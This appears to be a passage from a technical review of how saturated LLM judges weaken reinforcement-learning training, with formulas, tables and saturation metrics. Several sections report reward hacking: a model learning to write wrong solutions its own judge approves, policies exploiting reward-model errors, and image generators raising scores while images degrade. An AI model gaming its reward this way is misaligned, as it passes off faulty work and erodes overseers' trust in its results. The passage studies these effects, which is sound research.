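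The experiment compared two versions of the same training run, one in which the judge used the policy's current weights and one in which it kept the original weights while the policy trained. Both judges repeatedly scored a fixed probe set of good and bad images for the same prompts, built before training. The frozen judge's AUC stayed at 0.812, but the AUC of the judge that shared the policy's weights fell to 0.630. The training method sent no reward gradient through that judge, so its decline was purely a side effect of the policy's training.

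The images remained varied in both versions, so similarity among them did not cause the loss of discrimination. But freezing the judge was not enough to keep it useful. As the policy changed, the correlation between the frozen judge's scores and those of an outside panel of image-scoring models fell from 0.76 to 0.18 on the policy's current images. The policy was now producing images that the old judge could not score reliably. Updating the judge on its own labels brought only brief, progressively weaker recoveries.

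The experiment shows that a judge can lose discrimination without its scores bunching at the top, and that sharing weights with the policy is enough to cause this. The numbers do not apply to a language model that grades essays, because these judges did not write whole-number scores and the policies produced images.

*J-Zero* (2026) also lets the judge change during training but tries to keep the judge's biases from reinforcing themselves. It labels the answers in each judge-training pair by the roles of the policies that produced them, so the labels do not depend on the current judge's scores.

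### The answers become more alike

Even a perfectly stable judge will give similar scores to similar answers. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weakening of self-rewarding training mainly to the model's answers becoming more alike. As the model improves, its worst answer to a prompt improves along with its best, which leaves less contrast between them.

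The researchers ran four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini, which took no part in the training, scored the chosen and rejected answers from each round. The gap between the two groups' average scores shrank ninefold. The chosen and rejected answers also became more similar in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it uses to encode text.

Because an outside judge scored the answers, the smaller gap can't be the result of the model grading more leniently over time. But GPT-4o-mini used the same five-point rubric, so its scores may have bunched near the top as the answers improved. And the model still chose which answers went into each pair. If its judging got worse, it would have picked pairs more or less at random, and the average gap would have shrunk even if the answers were as varied as before. Scoring all the answers to each prompt,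 instead of only the selected two, would separate these explanations. The growing similarity of the representations supports the researchers' account, but it was also measured only on the selected pairs.

DPO uses only the order of the scores, so a pair scored 5 and 4.9 counts as much as one scored 5 and 1. But noise is more likely to reverse the order when the gap is small. Suppose the noise in each answer's score has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the true gap between two answers is 0.9 points, noise reverses their order about 2% of the time. If the gap shrinks ninefold to 0.1, this happens about 41% of the time, and the order within each training pair is only slightly more reliable than chance.

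Wang and colleagues point to another effect, which would occur even if every label were correct. For one pair, the DPO gradient, which determines how training changes the model's weights, is

gradient = −β × (1 − σ(r)) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. The constant β sets the strength of the training. The term 1 − σ(r) lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the policy learns to favour the chosen answer. The bracket moves the weights towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. If both answers would move the weights in the same direction, the two terms in the bracket cancel out, and the model learns almost nothing from the pair.

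The paper's theorem puts a limit on the size of the bracket:

‖∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)‖ ≤ C × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖

where *h* is an answer's internal representation and *C* is a finite number that depends on the pair. As the representations move together, the right-hand side shrinks and the gradient has to shrink with it. The result is similar to what happens when GRPO meets a dead group, although here the two answers may still have different scores.

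The theorem needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the gradient changes smoothly with the representation, which is plausible, and that texts match points in a continuous space one-to-one, which can only be an idealization because texts consist of discrete tokens. *C* can also differ from pair to pair, and if it grew as the answers became more alike, the gradient would not have to vanish. The theorem is therefore a reasonable explanation of why a model learns little from similar answers, but it does not prove that training must collapse in a real language model.

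Training in the experiment did not collapse as the score gap shrank. The win rate of ordinary self-rewarding on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose in every round, from 10.99% to 15.71%, 17.08% and 19.69%. On the harder Arena-Hard requests, its score peaked at 9.4 in the third round and fell to 8.8 in the fourth.

### Rejected answers from the past, chosen answers from the future

Wang and colleagues propose restoring the contrast by taking answers from different versions of the model. Each round has two phases. In the first, the current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one. The rejected answer is the initial model's lowest-scoring one, unless the current model wrote one that scored the same or lower. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.

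In the second phase, the future model generates seven more answers, and the current model scores them too. If the best new answer scores higher than the chosen answer from the first phase, it replaces it. The rejected answer stays the same. DPO then trains the current model on the revised pairs, and the program discards the future model.

Because each round trains two models, the researchers compared two rounds of this method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. They also tested the past model without the future one, and replaced the model's own judging with AutoJ-13B, a separate evaluation model. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B after the last round.

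| Training | Rounds | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 5.96% | 8.73% | 6.3 |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 4 | 19.69% | 19.92% | 8.8 |
| Past model only | 4 | 29.06% | 25.73% | 13.4 |
| Past and future models | 2 | 29.44% | 27.94% | 14.6 |
| Ordinary, judged by AutoJ-13B | 4 | 28.94% | 19.59% | 13.8 |
| Past and future, judged by AutoJ-13B | 2 | 35.40% | 19.87% | 22.4 |

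Nearly all of the gain in the uncorrected win rate came from the past model. Adding the future model raised it by only 0.38 points, though it helped somewhat more on the other two measures. Saturation may partly explain the small gain. A future answer replaces the chosen one only if it gets a strictly higher score, so once the current model has given its own best answer a 5, no future answer can replace it, however good. The paper does not report how often this happened.

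The results with AutoJ-13B suggest that the original loop had other weaknesses besides similar answers. Changing only the judge raised the ordinary method's win rate from 19.69% to 28.94%, almost as much as the past and future models did. That gain disappears after correcting for length, so AutoJ-13B may partly have rewarded longer answers. On Arena-Hard, however, the outside judge helped both methods.

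The benefit also varied between models. The new method nearly doubled the win rate on Qwen2.5 7B, from 18.14% to 35.90%, but added less than one percentage point on Llama 3.1 70B, from 32.91% to 33.66%. Wang and colleagues note that the method builds on ordinary self-rewarding, so it would not work for a model that self-rewarding fails to improve.

Other research also finds that answers converge. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports that self-improvement without new information typically levels off after two or three rounds, whatever the model's capacity. This may happen because the model settles on the same wrong answer to some questions.

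*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) tested for this loss of variety using pass@K, the share of questions for which at least one of *K* attempts is correct. During training, pass@K rose for small *K*, which means a typical attempt was getting better, but fell slightly for large *K*. The model could no longer solve some questions it had once solved on a lucky attempt, as one would expect if its attempts had become more alike.

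### Guarantees for self-rewarding training

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that repeated self-rewarding can stabilize a model instead of degrading it. A single round can fail badly if the initial model spreads its probability over many answers. Over several rounds, they argue, the influence of this poor start fades exponentially, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where *n* is the number of training examples per round. They think this explains the quick early gains and later plateau in experiments like those of Yuan and colleagues.

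The judge in the proof is not the kind that writes "4 out of 5". The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to writing it:

reward = log π(answer)

Such a reward can take any value, so exact ties are rare. The proof requires the model's most probable answer to lead the second most probable by at least a margin γ. Fu and colleagues consider this reasonable because exact ties have probability zero in models whose weights vary continuously. They also assume that the most probable answer always has at least some minimum probability *c*, and that the model can represent the best possible policy.

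None of this carries over to a judge that writes whole numbers from 0 to 5. It has only six possible scores, and ties are common, as the Meta-Rewarding figures show even after averaging. The proof also has no separate judging prompt, so it has no judge that could start to favor a score of 5. Its version of DPO uses the size of the reward difference, whereas the loop of Yuan and colleagues uses only the order.

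The error bound for *T* rounds is, leaving out logarithmic factors,

P(favourite answer has probability of 1 − δ or less) ≲ 1 / (γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

κ₀ measures how uncertain the initial model is. It is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most probable answer. The second term in the square bracket contains κ₀ and shrinks with every round, which is the basis for the claim that a poor start stops mattering. But the definition of *c* also covers the initial model, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/*c*. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, which does not shrink, so the bracket falls by at most half, however many rounds the training runs.

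For long answers, 1/√c is also enormous. If a model never gives any next token a probability above 0.9, its most likely 300-token answer has a probability of at most 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which makes 1/√c larger than seven million. With a few thousand examples per round, the bound is then too loose to be useful. It is more useful for short answers, such as a single number, where the model can give one answer a high probability from the start.

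The theorem counts training as successful if the model puts nearly all its probability on its own favourite answer, whether or not that answer is good. If a model gives one answer to each prompt a probability of 99%, all seven sampled answers will be identical for about 93% of prompts, leaving a judge nothing to compare. This outcome is an extreme form of the convergence that Wang and colleagues blame for the fading training signal. The two papers are compatible, because a model can become stable and consistent, as the theorem proves, and then stop learning from its own answers, as Wang and colleagues argue.

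Whether this consistency helps depends on how often the favourite answer is right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) studied rewards that come from the model itself, such as rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. At first, majority-vote training worked about as well as training on correct answers. Later its reward kept rising while accuracy on held-out problems fell, and every method of this type that the researchers tested showed the same rise and fall. Training amplified the model's initial preferences, including the wrong ones, and the researchers attribute the early gains to problems on which the model's confidence matched correctness.

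A judge that answers questions in words can fail in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned from its own yes-or-no verdicts on its solutions. Accuracy improved and then levelled off, and the researchers continued training far beyond that point. The model eventually learned to write incorrect solutions that received a "Yes", and accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. The language-model experiments by Yuan and colleagues, Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues stopped after at most four rounds, too early to rule out a similar decline.

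## What does a saturated judge do to training?

A saturated judge harms training in two ways. It gives every answer in many groups the same score, so the policy learns nothing from those groups. In other groups, one or two scores differ slightly, and GRPO can turn that difference into a large policy update.

### Three groups of eight answers

GRPO calculates the push that each answer receives, called its advantage, as follows:

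advantage = (score − group mean) / group SD

The table works this out for three groups of eight answers, scored out of 10.

| Scores | Mean | SD | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 10s | 10 | 0 | 0 for every answer |
| Seven 10s and one 9 | 9.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 for each 10, −2.65 for the 9 |
| 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 6.5 | 2.29 | +1.53, +1.09, +0.65, +0.22, −0.22, −0.65, −1.09, −1.53 |

For eight 10s, the formula gives 0/0, but programs usually add a tiny constant to the SD, so the advantages are zero. With the well-spread scores, the best answer gets the largest positive advantage and middling answers get advantages near zero.

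The single 9 gets a stronger push than any answer in the well-spread group because the SD is almost seven times smaller, which makes each point of difference count almost seven times as much. If the 9 were a 2, the advantages would be the same. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on self-play for open-ended tasks, points out that the squared advantages in a group always add up to the number of answers, unless all the scores are equal. A group whose scores differ only by one stray point therefore gets as much total weight as a group with large differences in quality.

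This is useful if the answer with the 9 really is worse. But suppose all eight answers are equally good and the judge gives a 9 instead of a 10 at random, 5% of the time. About 66% of groups are then dead, 28% contain one 9 and 6% contain more. Everything the policy learns from the remaining third of the groups is noise. These random updates partly cancel out over many prompts, so they mostly make training slower and less steady. A consistent bias does not cancel out, so if the judge takes a point off answers that lack a closing summary, the policy will learn to write one.

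### How often is a group dead?

Suppose each answer gets the top score with probability *s*, independently of the others. The probability that all *G* answers in a group get it is

P(all top scores) = s × s × … × s = s^G

At the 95.5% saturation rate that Han and colleagues recorded, about 69% of groups would be dead (0.955⁸). At 64%, the highest rate in the translation tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, only about 3% would be. The share rises steeply at high saturation rates, from 17% at a rate of 80% to 43% at 90%. Groups can also tie at a lower score, but this adds almost nothing when most scores are at the maximum.

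DPO pipelines lose prompts in the same way when they pair the best answer with the worst. With four answers per prompt, each scored once, a saturation rate of 95.5% would leave 83% of prompts without a usable pair.

More groups are dead in practice than the formula predicts, because the answers in a group are not independent. The same policy wrote them all for the same prompt, so they often share strengths and mistakes. Prompts also differ in difficulty. Suppose the judge gives the top score to 98% of answers on half of the prompts and to 30% on the other half. The overall rate is still 64%, but about 43% of groups are now dead instead of 3%. In the extreme case, every group gets either all top scores or none, and the share of groups with only top scores equals *s*.

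Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how often groups would be dead with right-or-wrong rewards, where a group is dead if its answers are all right or all wrong. They used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems for which Llama 3.1 8B had made 64 attempts each. Averaged over the problems, 44% of groups of eight would be dead, compared with less than 1% if the model solved every problem half the time. Increasing the group size to 64 would reduce the share only to 17%, partly because the model always or never solved 11.2% of the problems.

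In a simulated training run, the share of dead groups rose towards 100% as the policy mastered the problems. Equal scores were appropriate in those groups because every answer was correct. Some training programs filter out dead groups and sample replacements, which saves computation but does not fix a saturated judge.

A dead group can still change the policy if the training includes regularization, such as a penalty for moving away from the original model or a bonus for varied output. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into six buckets by how much their rewards varied. The part of the gradient that came from the rewards grew with that variation, while the part from regularization stayed flat. Regularization therefore dominated the updates on prompts whose rewards varied little. The researchers think this explains why some agents' reasoning becomes generic, so that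 it looks varied but hardly depends on the problem. Their rewards came from the tasks, not from an LLM judge, but regularization would have the same effect on groups whose responses a judge had scored equally.

### Correct rankings can still teach slowly

Learning also slows down when scores differ only slightly. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on how much a policy can learn from one prompt:

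‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 × L × γ × SD^(2/3)

*V* is the expected reward of the policy's answers, and its gradient ∇V shows how to change the weights to raise that reward. *L* is the length of the answers in tokens, and γ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. If the standard deviation of the rewards falls to a thousandth of its value, the limit on the gradient's size falls to a hundredth.

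*V* does not appear on the right-hand side, so learning can stall even when all the answers are mediocre, if their rewards are nearly equal. A small SD guarantees a small gradient, but the gradient can also be small when the SD is large.

Adam, the usual optimizer, does not solve the problem because it rescales the combined gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt with nearly equal rewards still contributes little compared with the others. The researchers found many such prompts in three of the seven data sets of GRUE, a text-generation benchmark. The average reward on these prompts was poor, and reinforcement learning barely improved it. Raising the learning rate or encouraging more varied output was not enough. A short phase of supervised training on good answers worked better. On some data sets, using 1% of the inputs for this phase achieved 96% of the reward from using all of them.

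A follow-up, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, concerns how long training takes. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

1 / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum ten times longer. The minimum applies to both the true reward and the reward used in training.

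As a result, training can be slower with a more accurate reward model. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the model ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart their scores are. A model that scores three answers 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 can therefore be as accurate as one that scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The researchers prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast if it gives one very good answer a much higher reward than the rest.

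Both results assume exact gradients and extremely small training steps. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate models also assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, so what it learns about one answer doesn't carry over to similar ones.

The theory also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores. If a judge ranked answers perfectly but compressed its scores into a tenth of the range, that division would undo the compression. Real saturated judges usually lose some of the ranking too, because rounding turns small gaps between scores into ties and noise reverses others.

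The researchers tested the idea on Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, using the reward model ArmoRM as a stand-in for true human preferences. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of answers and made a version of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but squeezed its scores together. The training method, RLOO, compares each answer's score with the average score of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows some of the reward models on a common scale.

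| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on a half-and-half mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on answers from an existing data set | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM, the "true" reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

Training with the squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imperfect models worked better than the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was higher, at 0.940. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models.

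Accuracy matters more in longer runs. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward stopped rising sooner and could fall as the policy learned to exploit the model's mistakes. When a judge only has to pick the best of several finished answers, a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice, however close together its scores are.

### Small gaps, full-size pushes

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can restore a weak signal, but it also amplifies noise. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) proves more generally that an error of fixed size disturbs the normalized scores more as the group's spread shrinks.

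Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, worked out how often noise makes GRPO push in the wrong direction. For an answer whose true quality is one SD from the group mean, the probability of a push in the right direction is

P(right direction) = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the true quality differences divided by the variance of the noise. Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *x*. Judges A and B, the invented judges with equal observed variance but reliabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, have SNRs of 1/9 and 9. With groups of eight, judge A pushes such an answer in the right direction 64% of the time and judge B 99.9% of the time. GRPO gives both judges' scores the same total weight.

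Scoring the same text again may not reveal this noise. Zheng and colleagues took 60 travel plans, each for a party of two to eight people, and made 55 versions of each that differed only in wording or layout. Gemini 3 Flash gave an unchanged plan the same score every time, but its scores varied across versions of the same plan. The variance was highest for medium-quality plans for five people, where it averaged 1.72, an SD of about 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. The answers in a GRPO group always differ in wording, so this noise affects training even if the judge always gives identical text the same score.

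The spacing of the possible scores matters too. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films using Reddit threads in which several people had answered each request. One version of the reward was the share of responders who had named the recommended film. With 40 responders, the possible rewards are 1/40 apart. Suppose one of eight recommendations matches a film that a single responder named, and the other seven match nothing. After division by the group's SD, the match gets the same advantage as it would if all 40 had named the film, so GRPO has amplified one vote 40-fold. Right-or-wrong rewards largely avoid this problem because, in groups of eight, their SD varies by a factor of at most 1.51 when it isn't zero.

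The votes in that experiment came from people, but the arithmetic applies to any scale. A one-point gap can count as much as a nine-point gap on a scale from 1 to 10, and as much as a 100-point gap on a scale from 0 to 100. A finer scale can therefore make noise more harmful if the judge does not use the extra values meaningfully.

The 40-fold amplification is a worst case. In one run with the averaged reward, the policy drifted extremely far from its starting point after about 850 steps. But the same reward trained another model successfully with list length controlled.

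Image generation provides a clearer example of harm. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that pointwise reward models gave similar images nearly equal scores. As training continued, scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark under one reward model and oversaturated in colour under another. The paper attributes this to an "illusory advantage", in which dividing by a tiny SD exaggerates trivial differences. Its formula makes the gradient proportional to 1/SD, but only if the gaps between scores stay fixed. The gaps actually shrink along with the SD, so these groups get the same total weight as others even though their scores contain much less information. The darkening also fits a consistent bias better than random noise, which would have pushed the images in different directions.

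### Scaling by the batch

One remedy is to keep subtracting the group's mean but divide by the SD of the whole batch. If the three groups in the first table formed a batch, its SD would be 1.34. The stray 9's advantage would then go from −2.65 to −0.65, and that of the best answer in the well-spread group from +1.53 to +2.62, which shifts weight to the group with real differences.

Batch-level scaling works only if the batch contains such groups. Suppose that seven of ten groups consist entirely of 10s and the other three each contain a single 9. The seven uniform groups lower the batch SD to 0.18, so each 9 gets an advantage of −4.83, almost twice as strong as under ordinary GRPO. Batch-level scaling therefore helps when a few groups are saturated, but it can make matters worse when the judge is saturated on nearly every prompt.

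The experimental results are mixed. In the film-recommendation experiment, Li and colleagues compared both kinds of scaling on a two-billion-parameter model, using the averaged reward. With group-level scaling, the model's top 20 recommendations included 22.53% of the films that people had named, compared with 21.95% with batch-level scaling. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), in which LLM agents designed training algorithms, describes a version that also limited advantages to between −3 and 3. This limit was meant to suppress amplified noise, but the version did not improve performance on hard tasks.

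There are also good reasons for the original division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly seen the division stabilize training and reduce the number of samples needed. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found that, in simulated control tasks, it barely changed the mean score in all but one setting. In two of those settings, the groups' SDs were mostly within a factor of three of each other. A saturated judge is a harder case, because the scores in some groups may reflect real differences while those in others differ only by a stray point.

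### A saturated judge in a coding experiment

Han and colleagues provide a rare direct comparison between a saturated LLM judge and a reward model trained to discriminate. In their system, TraceLift, a policy called the planner writes a reasoning trace for a programming problem. A second model, the executor, uses the trace to write code, and automatic tests check the code. Only the planner learns. Its reward is

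reward = 0.5 × test result + 0.5 × trace quality × uplift

Uplift is the executor's success rate with the trace minus its success rate without it. Both versions of the experiment calculated uplift this way, but they took the trace-quality score from different sources.

In one version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored each trace directly with a rubric that included plan quality and the coherence of the steps. Of 600 logged samples, 573 received a perfect 1.0, and the mean was 0.990, so the other 27 averaged about 0.78. If the 600 samples formed 75 groups of eight, at least 48 groups would contain only perfect scores, even if each of the 27 lower scores fell in a different group. The researchers did not check the 573 traces by hand, so some of the perfect scores may have been deserved.

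The other version used a reward model trained on planted errors. The researchers started with 6,000 mathematics and programming problems, each with a good reasoning trace, and had a language model insert small errors into copies of each trace. The programming errors included missing edge cases, off-by-one mistakes and unsuitable algorithms. An LLM judge that could see the correct solution then graded all the traces. The reward model learned to predict these grades and to score each original trace above its flawed copies.

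The reward model scored the original above a flawed copy in 99.15% of 1,887 pairs from mathematics problems held back from training. The rate was slightly lower, at 97.79%, when the flaw was a small arithmetic slip. The originals averaged 0.933 and the flawed copies 0.273. The test used the same kinds of planted errors as the training data, so a planner's natural mistakes may be harder to spot.

The table shows the percentage of programming tasks solved on the first attempt, with Qwen2.5 7B as the planner. "Tests only" means training on the test results without a score for the trace.

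| Benchmark | Untrained planner | Tests only | Direct LLM judge | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 68.90 | 70.12 | 67.07 | 72.56 |
| HumanEval+ | 60.37 | 61.59 | 62.20 | 64.02 |
| MBPP | 58.00 | 59.00 | 58.80 | 61.20 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.50 | 32.75 | 31.75 | 36.00 |
| All tasks together | 50.49 | 52.28 | 51.54 | 54.89 |

The trained reward model beat the direct judge on all four benchmarks and by 3.35 percentage points overall. Using the direct judge was slightly worse than using no judge, but the gap was only about nine of more than 1,200 tasks and could be due to chance.

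Training with a judge that nearly always gives 1.0 should produce a result close to training on tests alone. When the quality score is constant, the reward depends only on the test result and the uplift. The uplift subtracts the success rate without a trace, which is the same for every trace written for a problem if the program estimates it once per problem. GRPO's subtraction of the mean then removes that rate, leaving only the executor's success, measured several times.

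The judge's rare lower scores could still harm training. Suppose all eight traces lead to working code and have the same positive uplift. A model trained on tests alone would learn nothing from this group. But if the judge gives seven traces 1.0 and one 0.9, their advantages are again +0.38 and −2.65, respectively. Han and colleagues also suspect that comparisons within small groups amplify the judge's noise, but they did not measure how much this contributed to the lower result.

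Discrimination alone did not produce the gain either. When the researchers added the trained reward model's score to the test result without multiplying it by uplift, the planner solved 51.55% of tasks, almost the same as with the saturated judge. The trained model could recognize a well-reasoned trace, but its score helped only when the reward also depended on whether the trace made the executor more successful.

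## How can saturation be detected?

Existing scores are enough to compute several signs of saturation, but stronger evidence requires extra judge calls, human labels or answers with known flaws. The table lists the main measurements, starting with those that take the least effort. Here *p* is the share of answers that receive a particular score, and *G* is the number of answers to one prompt.

| Measurement | Formula | Extra cost | What it misses |
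|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation rate | Answers with the maximum score / all answers | None | Bunching below the maximum; whether the answers deserved it |
| Tie rate | Pairs with equal scores / all pairs of answers to the same prompt | None | Whether the tied answers really differ |
| Score levels used | Number of different scores in the log | None | How often each score occurs |
| Entropy | −Σ p × log₂ p | None | Whether scores differ within a prompt |
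| Within-prompt SD | √(Σ (score − prompt mean)² / G), averaged over prompts | None | Whether the spread is noise |
| Reliability | Between-answer variance / observed variance | Several judge calls per answer | Steady mistakes |
| Agreement with an anchor | For example, pairs in the right order / all pairs | Human labels or exact answers | Answers unlike those in the anchor set |

### What an existing log can reveal

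The number of different scores a judge uses is easy to count but can be a misleading measure of how finely the judge discriminates. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) had three judges score 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts in five formats. On the 0–100 scale, each judge used between 33 and 37 different values, but between 75% and almost 100% of the scores were multiples of five. The count gives a value used twice the same weight as one used nearly 3,800 times. It also depends on sample size, and fell from 37 to about 28 when only a third of the data was used.

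Entropy accounts for how often the judge uses each score. It is zero when every answer gets the same score and highest when the judge uses every score equally often. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of levels, which is the number of equally used scores that would have the same entropy. In the invented example of ten answers, the saturated judge gave eight 10s and two 9s, so its entropy is 0.72 bits, or 1.6 effective levels. The discriminating judge's entropy is 3.12 bits, or 8.7 effective levels.

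A simpler version is 1 / Σp². Σp² is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the log have equal scores, so this version is the reciprocal of the whole log's tie rate. By this measure, Gondara and colleagues found that the 0–100 scale effectively had 7 to 10 levels, the 1–5 scale 3 to 4, and accept or reject at most 2.

Entropy can also show whether a judge is consistent only because it always gives the same answer. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures whether 25 judges keep their verdicts when the wording of the prompt changes. A judge that always answered "yes" would get a perfect result, so the paper also reports the entropy of the verdicts, which would be 0 bits for that judge. The lowest value was 0.881 bits, on a task where an even split between two verdicts would give 1 bit, so none of the judges had collapsed onto one answer.

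Calculating these figures over the whole log can hide a collapse. If a judge gives all eight answers to one prompt a 9 and all eight answers to another a 6, the log has an entropy of 1 bit, even though the judge hasn't separated any answers to the same prompt. A monitor should calculate ties and spread separately for each prompt. One useful figure is the share of prompts on which several answers tie for the top score, because a system that picks the best answer then has to choose at random. Gondara and colleagues found such ties on 40–47% of prompts with a 0–100 scale and on 77–78% when the judge could only accept or reject.

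The within-prompt SD measures the spread in scores available to GRPO, but it can be high even when most answers tie. A group with seven 10s and one 2 has an SD of 2.65, although 21 of its 28 pairs are ties. A group scored 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 3 has no ties but a lower SD of 2.29. A monitor should also calculate the SD separately for each judge, because some judges are more generous than others. On MindEval, a benchmark of therapy conversations, Zhu and colleagues found that such differences between judges produced roughly ten times as much variance as differences between scenarios or between repeated conversations.

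### Repeated scores and the problem of perfect agreement

To separate real differences from noise, a team has to run the judge several times on the same answers and calculate its reliability. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran GPT-4o mini as the judge ten times on each of 200 items per task. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide. These widths were small compared with the full range of scores across models but similar to the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking, so the judge could sort models into broad tiers but could not reliably order them within a tier.

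Komarla and Szymanski (2026), in *MERCI Cards*, give a rule for what to do when all scores are identical, as part of their framework for using language models in high-stakes fields such as criminal justice. One measure they use for agreement between human reviewers is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Like the reliability ratio, alpha is undefined when all scores are identical. A program that recorded the undefined value as 1, or perfect agreement, would rank a constant judge as the most reliable. Under the MERCI rule, the team instead checks for a ceiling effect and flags the criterion for revision, because constant scores carry no signal. The rule concerns human reviewers, but the same reasoning applies to repeated runs of an LLM judge.

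A judge can also give varied, steady scores and still miss something important. In *Reels-RSI*, Lin (2026) studied an agent that writes short explainer videos as code and revises its own instructions. Lin compared videos on eight topics made before and after a revision, and had a judge score each of the 16 videos three times with a rubric. On a scale from 20 to 100, the median standard deviation of a video's three scores was 1.3 and the largest was 2.7. The new videos scored only 0.8 points higher on average, which could easily be chance.

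Lin describes the rubric as stable but says it "sees little". The judge did respond to the videos, since the results for single topics ranged from 9.9 points in favour of the old version to 8.7 points in favour of the new one, far more than re-scoring noise can explain. These differences nearly cancelled out across topics. But the judge missed a change in content that Lin found by reading the scripts: the new videos left out 13 facts that the old ones had stated and added only six. The judge received still frames and a digest of the storyboard, so it had little chance of detecting this, however often it scored the same video.

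### A saturation index for benchmarks

When a judge compares whole models, the simplest measure of saturation is the range of their average scores. Fahimi and colleagues had a judge rate summaries by five models on three public data sets, and every average hallucination score was between 9.97 and 10 out of 10. Interpreting such a narrow range requires comparing it with the noise.

The saturation index in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* does this for benchmarks that measure accuracy. It takes the accuracy of the best model, s₁, and of the fifth-best, s₅, and divides the gap between them by its standard error (SE):

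SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here *n* is the number of test items. An index close to 1 means the gap between the top models is much smaller than the uncertainty. On MATH-500, which has 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The standard error was 3.4 percentage points, so R was 0.30 and the index was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 very difficult questions, the gap was 11.4 points, R was 1.23 and the index was 0.22.

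The formula divides by √n instead of *n* so that very large test sets do not dominate. With *n*, the standard error on MATH-500 would be 0.7 points and the index would fall from 0.92 to 0.14. The paper reports that the order of the 60 benchmarks stays similar under this change, but only 18.3% stay in the same one of five saturation classes. The standard error also assumes accuracy-like scores, so benchmarks that use an LLM judge need their own estimate of variance, which repeated scoring could supply.

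### Agreement with an anchor

An anchor can show whether tied answers really differ if the measure of agreement does not hide the ties. Calculating agreement twice, first counting ties as failures and then as successes, gives the tie rate as the difference between the two results. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, counting ties as successes raises the larger Llama judge's agreement from 50.1% to 92.6%, so 42.5% of the pairs were ties. The smaller InternLM2.5 judge's agreement rises from 16.9% to 85.9%, so 69% were ties.

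Kendall's tau-b, a common measure of rank agreement, can give a high score to a judge that produces many ties. Suppose the correct order of three answers is A, B, C, and the judge accepts A and B but rejects C. It orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties the third. Tau-a, which doesn't adjust for ties, is 2/3. Tau-b does adjust and is 2/√(2 × 3), or 0.82, although a system using this judge would have to choose between A and B at random. Gondara and colleagues found that, with a DeepSeek model as the judge, the accept-or-reject format ranked first of the five formats on tau-b and last on tau-a.

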